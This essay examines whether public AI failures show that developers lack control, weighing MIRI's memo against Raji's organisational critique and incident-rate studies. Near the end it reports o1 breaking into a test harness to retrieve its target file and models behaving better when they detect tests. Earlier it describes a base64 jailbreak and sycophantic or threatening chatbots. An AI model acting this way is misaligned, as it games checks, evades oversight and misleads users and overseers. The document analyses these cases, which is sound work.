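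In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says their access can include source code, training data, unfinished models and conversations with staff, depending on the assessment. Apollo will check whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will study the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that uses rewards, and Goodfire will look inside models as they are trained. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour. A similar review in 2025 might have found that none of the company's tests measured flattery.

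Apollo's assessors have some independence from OpenAI. Zvi quotes Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. A team of six will work at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove information because it is confidential, but not simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

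Zvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of a promise by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. They also appear to give the assessors no power to stop a launch. The agreements should make it harder for OpenAI to overlook a fault or keep it quiet, which is valuable. But the company could still launch GPT-4o's update over an assessor's objections, though it would have to expect the assessor to publish them.

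### Learning from the public

Microsoft's Peter Lee and Kevin Scott argued that some faults appear only in public use, and OpenAI says much the same about subtle changes in tone. They are partly right, because a fixed set of test questions cannot cover the changing uses that hundreds of millions of people find for a chatbot. OpenAI, for example, had not made personal advice a primary focus of its work on ChatGPT, and had seen less of this use a year earlier.

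But the people who encounter a fault usually do not benefit from its discovery. OpenAI learned to test for sycophancy, and later users got a better product. Anyone who made an impulsive decision in those few days in April bore the consequences without having agreed to the risk. Patients in a medical trial, by contrast, know they are taking part, and doctors have usually looked for the obvious dangers beforehand.

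Public release is a reasonable way to find faults that a company could not have found with modest effort, if the likely harm is small and the company can quickly reverse the change. A new chatbot that tells bad jokes would meet this standard. The GPT-4o update did not, because OpenAI already knew about the risk of sycophancy, its testers had noticed something odd, and a few days' work could have produced a test. OpenAI also had not announced the update in advance or described it adequately in its release notes, so a user whose ideas ChatGPT suddenly began calling brilliant had little reason to suspect that the software had changed.

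## Do these cases show that developers lack control?

Some writers think that failures like the GPT-4o update show a general weakness in how companies control AI, while others blame careless companies. The table compares the main cases, and its last column shows whether the operator gave outsiders evidence that it had removed the cause of the fault.

| Case | Stated intent | What happened | Who found it | Response | Repair shown? |
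|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's hiring tool | Pick the best applicants | It marked down women and recommended unqualified people | Amazon | Edited the programs, then closed the project by early 2017 | No |
| Google Photos | Sort pictures by what they show | It labelled two Black people as gorillas | A user | Blocked the label after 14 hours | No |
| Tay | Entertain young Americans | It posted racist abuse | Users | Withdrew the bot after about 16 hours | No |
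| Bing's chatbot | Help people search | It threatened users and declared its love for one | Users | Capped conversations ten days after launch | No, though labelling the text may have helped |
| Gemini's pictures | Show a range of people | It changed the ethnicity of historical figures | Users | Withdrew pictures of people about three weeks after launch | No |
| GPT-4o | Be helpful without flattery | It flattered users | Testers in part, then users and staff | Changed the instructions after three days and began a rollback the next day | In part: the rollback worked, but OpenAI gave only a likely cause |
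| Grok's posts, July 2025 | Be frank, engaging and truthful | It praised Hitler | Users | Removed old instructions after 16 hours and deleted posts | In part: xAI said experiments had identified three lines |
| Grok's edited photographs | Edit pictures on request | It made sexualised pictures of real people | The public | Patched the feature after a backlash | No |
| AI Overviews on nationalities | Summarise search results | Its safety warnings depended on nationality | Users | Asked for context or removed summaries by late August 2026 | No |

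Amazon itself found the bias in its tool, and OpenAI's testers partly noticed the flattery, but the public exposed all the other faults. A "no" in the last column means only that outsiders have not seen evidence of a repair, which companies rarely publish. The column is therefore weaker evidence that developers lack control than it may seem.

### The argument from past failures

*AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* is a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that AI much smarter than people could cause human extinction. MIRI says developers "grow" modern AI through automated training instead of designing it. The memo describes how Grok praised Hitler and how Musk failed to correct it through the system prompt. MIRI argues that engineers understand these systems so poorly that they "can't fix the root issue" in such cases and can only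 "patch local issues" by trial and error.

Chicago Policy Review notes that AI systems keep misbehaving even though AI companies have good reason to prevent it, since they face lawsuits and bad publicity when it happens.

The argument is that the companies had the means and motive to prevent these failures, but their systems still behaved in ways they did not intend. Afterwards, the companies could block an output or withdraw a product, but they could not find the cause and remove it. Developers therefore have little direct control over what they build, and this lack of control will matter more as AI becomes more capable.

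People have argued since Tay that such failures show developers lack control. Soon after Microsoft withdrew the bot, Dhar wrote in *How can we control intelligent systems no one fully understands?* that it is "very difficult to control adaptive learning machines in complex environments". Later that year, *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, by Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016), listed 16 failures since 1959, including those of Google Photos and Tay. (The second author's name appears to be a joke about Microsoft's spelling checker.) The paper drew a general rule, "An AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X", and used it to predict new failures.

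They predicted, among other things, that software for screening employees would be systematically biased and therefore hire poor performers. Amazon already knew about its tool's bias, but the public learned of it only in 2018, when Dastin's sources described both faults.

The prediction was good, but the rule behind it is little help in judging whether developers have control. It doesn't specify how often or when a system will fail, so it is true of any machine. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker also predicted that joke-writing software would sometimes fail to be funny. Their list of failures includes a champion Go program that lost a game, which has no bearing on whether its makers controlled it.

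### Did the companies do what they could?

Companies want to avoid scandals, but they also want to launch before their rivals, and before launch a scandal is only a possibility. Microsoft brought forward the announcement of Bing's chatbot to counter Google, and OpenAI overruled its uneasy testers. Google could probably have found Gemini's fault by testing a single historical request. These companies had means of control that they did not use, so their failures are poor evidence of how much control they could have achieved.

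Scott and Yampolskiy graded failures by how hard they would have been to prevent. They judged Tay preventable "with some difficulty". They judged the Google Photos label, and a group of biased systems that included Amazon's tool, preventable "with great difficulty". They graded none of these as unpreventable, although their scale included that grade. This is a notable concession from Yampolskiy, who is one of the best-known proponents of the argument from past failures.

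The argument that developers lack control is stronger where a company clearly tried to prevent the failure. The blog Astral Codex Ten made this case in December 2022, just after ChatGPT's launch. OpenAI had worked hard to prevent offensive and dangerous answers, but users still got ChatGPT to explain how to hot-wire a car by writing the request in base 64, a code that turns text into a string of letters and digits. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had similar trouble when it trained a model to write stories without violence. It had to find and penalise 6,000 bad outputs to halve the failure rate, and clever prompts still got round the training.

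If every further 6,000 examples halved the failure rate again, a model that used to fail once in 1,000 conversations would fail about once in a million after 60,000 examples. Its developers would have a lot of control over how it treats ordinary users, but somebody determined to find a remaining failure could keep looking. Each halving would probably take more work than the last, because testers have to find the bad outputs first, and these would become rarer.

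According to MIRI, people have got round the restrictions on every AI so far, often within hours of its release. This is better evidence of limited control than Tay's tweets, because the developers had tried hard to prevent it. But it mostly concerns control over what hostile users can make a system do.

### Was the behaviour against the company's wishes?

GPT-4o is the clearest case of a lack of control, because OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged flattery before the update. Amazon's software, by contrast, learned from past applicants, as Amazon designed it to. xAI wanted Grok to offend some people, and allowed it to undress people in photographs when users asked.

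Dhar quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener's warning that people had better be sure "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose we really desire". Wiener was worried about a machine that does pursue the purpose it was given. If that purpose is wrong, the obvious remedy is to choose a better one, which an operator can do without any new technique for controlling AI.

This objection applies well to the edited photographs but less well to Gemini's pictures. Google knew what it wanted, but its tuning did not make the model produce it. A company that cannot foresee the effects of its instructions has only partial control over the result, even if the system follows them.

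### Patches, repairs and ordinary software

MIRI's claim that developers cannot remove the cause of a fault is better supported, but overstated. The memo links Grok's praise of Hitler to the instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, but doesn't mention the retired instructions that xAI blamed. By removing those instructions, xAI probably removed the trigger, though not everything in the model that contributed.

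A company can also change a model's behaviour a great deal without fully understanding the model. Mengesha and colleagues used OpenAI's figures to estimate how ChatGPT's default model handled difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. Until July 2025, about 40% of its answers were what OpenAI wanted. The share rose to about 80% in August and 92% in October, as OpenAI introduced new models. These are rough estimates based on the company's own tests, and 8% is a high failure rate on such a subject. Still, a company with little control over its models could hardly have improved them so much in a few months.

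Ordinary programs fail too, and their makers also patch them or go back to earlier versions, so a failure, or even a rollback, doesn't distinguish AI from other software. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) cites the legal scholar Bryan Choi's point that no amount of testing can guarantee that complex software is free of bugs.

Engineers can fix an ordinary program by correcting the faulty line. OpenAI could name several changes that had probably made GPT-4o flatter people, but it could not remove the flattery by editing the model directly. Chicago Policy Review quotes OpenAI researchers who conceded in 2024 that nobody can easily break such a system down into identifiable parts. They concluded that people cannot reason about its safety as they would about a car's.

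### Failures of organisation

Deborah Raji, the researcher who noticed the skewed training photos at Clarifai, reads these cases differently. She starts from the idea that even when a car kills someone, the main cause may be outside the car. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) discusses a self-driving Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018.

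The software in Uber's test car had not identified the pedestrian as she crossed the road away from a crosswalk. The operator in the car, who was supposed to intervene, had been looking at a phone. Uber's managers could check afterwards how their operators behaved, but rarely did. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". Raji and Dobbe argue that everyone should have expected mistakes from a car that was still being tested, so the neglected precautions mattered more than the software's error. They criticise AI safety researchers for concentrating on the developer's control over the system, when the reported cause of such accidents is hardly ever a technical malfunction.

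Raji and colleagues make a broader case from 283 failures reported between 2012 and 2021. Many came from identifiable decisions. One failure in Idaho, for example, can be understood without knowing how neural networks work. The state built a formula to limit the assistance it paid to people with disabilities. Its data were so bad that it had to throw out two-thirds of the records, but it used the rest anyway.

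On this reading, the remedies already exist. American regulators can act against a company that makes misleading claims about its product, even if no one can explain how the product works. Companies can also adopt internal audits and safety standards like those in aviation. Raji and colleagues call the fear of losing control of a highly intelligent AI "extremely premature", because so many AI products do not work.

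*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, similarly treats harm as the joint result of what a model can do, how people use it and where a company deploys it.

The organisational reading fits most of the cases in the table. Raji told AlgorithmWatch in 2020 that companies were only beginning to set up formal ways of testing for such faults, and that their engineers mainly heard about the faults from outsiders. Users found most of the faults in the table, and in nearly every case the company had neglected some modest precaution.

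MIRI's memo does not discuss this reading, but a defender could reply that Uber needed an attentive operator because its software was unreliable. An attentive operator might have saved the woman's life, but the car would still have failed to recognise her. Companies most need close supervision when they cannot fully decide what a system will do, so poor supervision does not show that a company had good control of its system.

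The two sides also disagree less than they seem to. Raji and colleagues object that worries about superintelligence assume the industry "can get AI systems to execute on any clearly declared objectives", which they think it can't. MIRI would agree that it can't, but concludes that far more capable systems would be extremely dangerous, whereas Raji and colleagues conclude that many products should never have gone on sale.

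Cases in which a company tested carefully can help to distinguish negligence from limited direct control over a model. OpenAI's internal processes worked when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, but the company had still trained a model whose behaviour it did not want. This is better evidence of limited direct control than most of the public scandals, where negligence alone could explain much of what happened.

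### Famous failures and quiet ones

These cases are well known because something went wrong, so they don't show how often AI products fail. Suppose ten AI products cause scandals in a year. If companies released 50 products that year, one in five failed badly, but if they released 5,000, only one in 500 did.

AI systems seldom make the news for behaving as intended, as when a chatbot refuses to praise Hitler. But some failures also go unreported. In Michigan, software wrongly accused more than 20,000 people of unemployment fraud, and one man had to file for bankruptcy before the state cleared him two years later. His case became public, but a job applicant may never find out that a biased program rejected them. The famous cases show that large companies can release badly faulty systems, but these cases could make such faults seem either more or less common than they are.

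Incident databases cannot settle whether developers lack control. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), the paper that introduced the AI Incident Database, says the database should help developers answer the question "what can go wrong when someone deploys this system"? Developers can use it for that without knowing how often anything goes wrong.

Comparing companies by their number of incidents is just as risky. *Whose Risks Count?* links OpenAI to more incidents than any company that files reports with the American financial regulator, except Google's parent, Alphabet. But hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT and journalists watch it closely, so the high count doesn't mean OpenAI has less control over its models than a small firm with no recorded incidents.

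Mengesha and colleagues show how much a database can miss. They estimated that in 2024 chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, in about 2.4 million conversations with Americans seeking support. They found two matching entries for that year in the AI Incident Database.

For 2025 the estimate rose to 4 million, but the number of conversations in which people sought such support also rose, from about 4 million to 12 million. The share that went badly therefore fell from about 60% to 33%. More people got a harmful answer even though the chatbots had improved, so the higher total does not by itself show a loss of control. These numbers are uncertain because the researchers applied OpenAI's figures to every company's chatbots. Their model gives only a 59% chance that use grew while harm per conversation fell.

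*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern across the most advanced AI systems. The researchers combined database entries, lawsuits and company reports into an index of incidents, and compared it with an index of use. Between 2023 and 2025 incidents nearly quadrupled, but use grew about 19-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. This rate still fell when they left out any one source of data.

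Trout and colleagues acknowledge that this measure covers only three years and counts banned accounts, which partly reflect how hard a company looks for abuse. They also suspect that the press reports a smaller share of incidents as AI becomes routine, which would make the improvement look larger than it is. The figures are still a useful corrective to a growing list of scandals.

### Will it matter more with more capable systems?

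Fewer failures per use is good news only if the failures do not become much worse. Trout and colleagues think the worst ones are becoming more serious. In 2022 a typical embarrassment was a chatbot that invented a refund policy, but by 2025 families were suing over deaths.

Astral Codex Ten accepted that patching might be good enough for ChatGPT and the next few products. OpenAI could keep collecting bad outputs and training against them until only experts and a few obsessives could break the system, as with most computer security. This approach fails once a single mistake would be disastrous or an AI behaves well only when watched. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker make a similar distinction between today's systems and a superintelligent one, which might leave no chance to recover from its first failure.

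The cases in the table are weak evidence for this step. Tay could do little damage beyond its tweets, which were public. MIRI therefore relies on other evidence, such as a hacking test of OpenAI's model o1. The server that o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model got into the software that ran the test and started the server with instructions to send back the secret file o1 needed to find.

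Like Amazon's tool, o1 pursued the goal it was given in a way its makers had not intended. But Amazon's tool could only produce a bad score, while o1 could find another way to reach its goal and act on it. A careless request can therefore cause a more serious problem when the system is more capable, even if the developer has no less control than before. However, the test asked o1 to hack, so it doesn't show what o1 would do in ordinary work.

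MIRI also cites research in which models behaved better when they recognised that they were being tested. This threatens control more directly than anything in the table. OpenAI could roll back GPT-4o because users had seen the flattery, and it could cancel GPT-6.1 Astra because the model misbehaved in its tests. If a model behaved well whenever it detected a test, and users could not easily notice its faults, the company might not know there was anything to correct.
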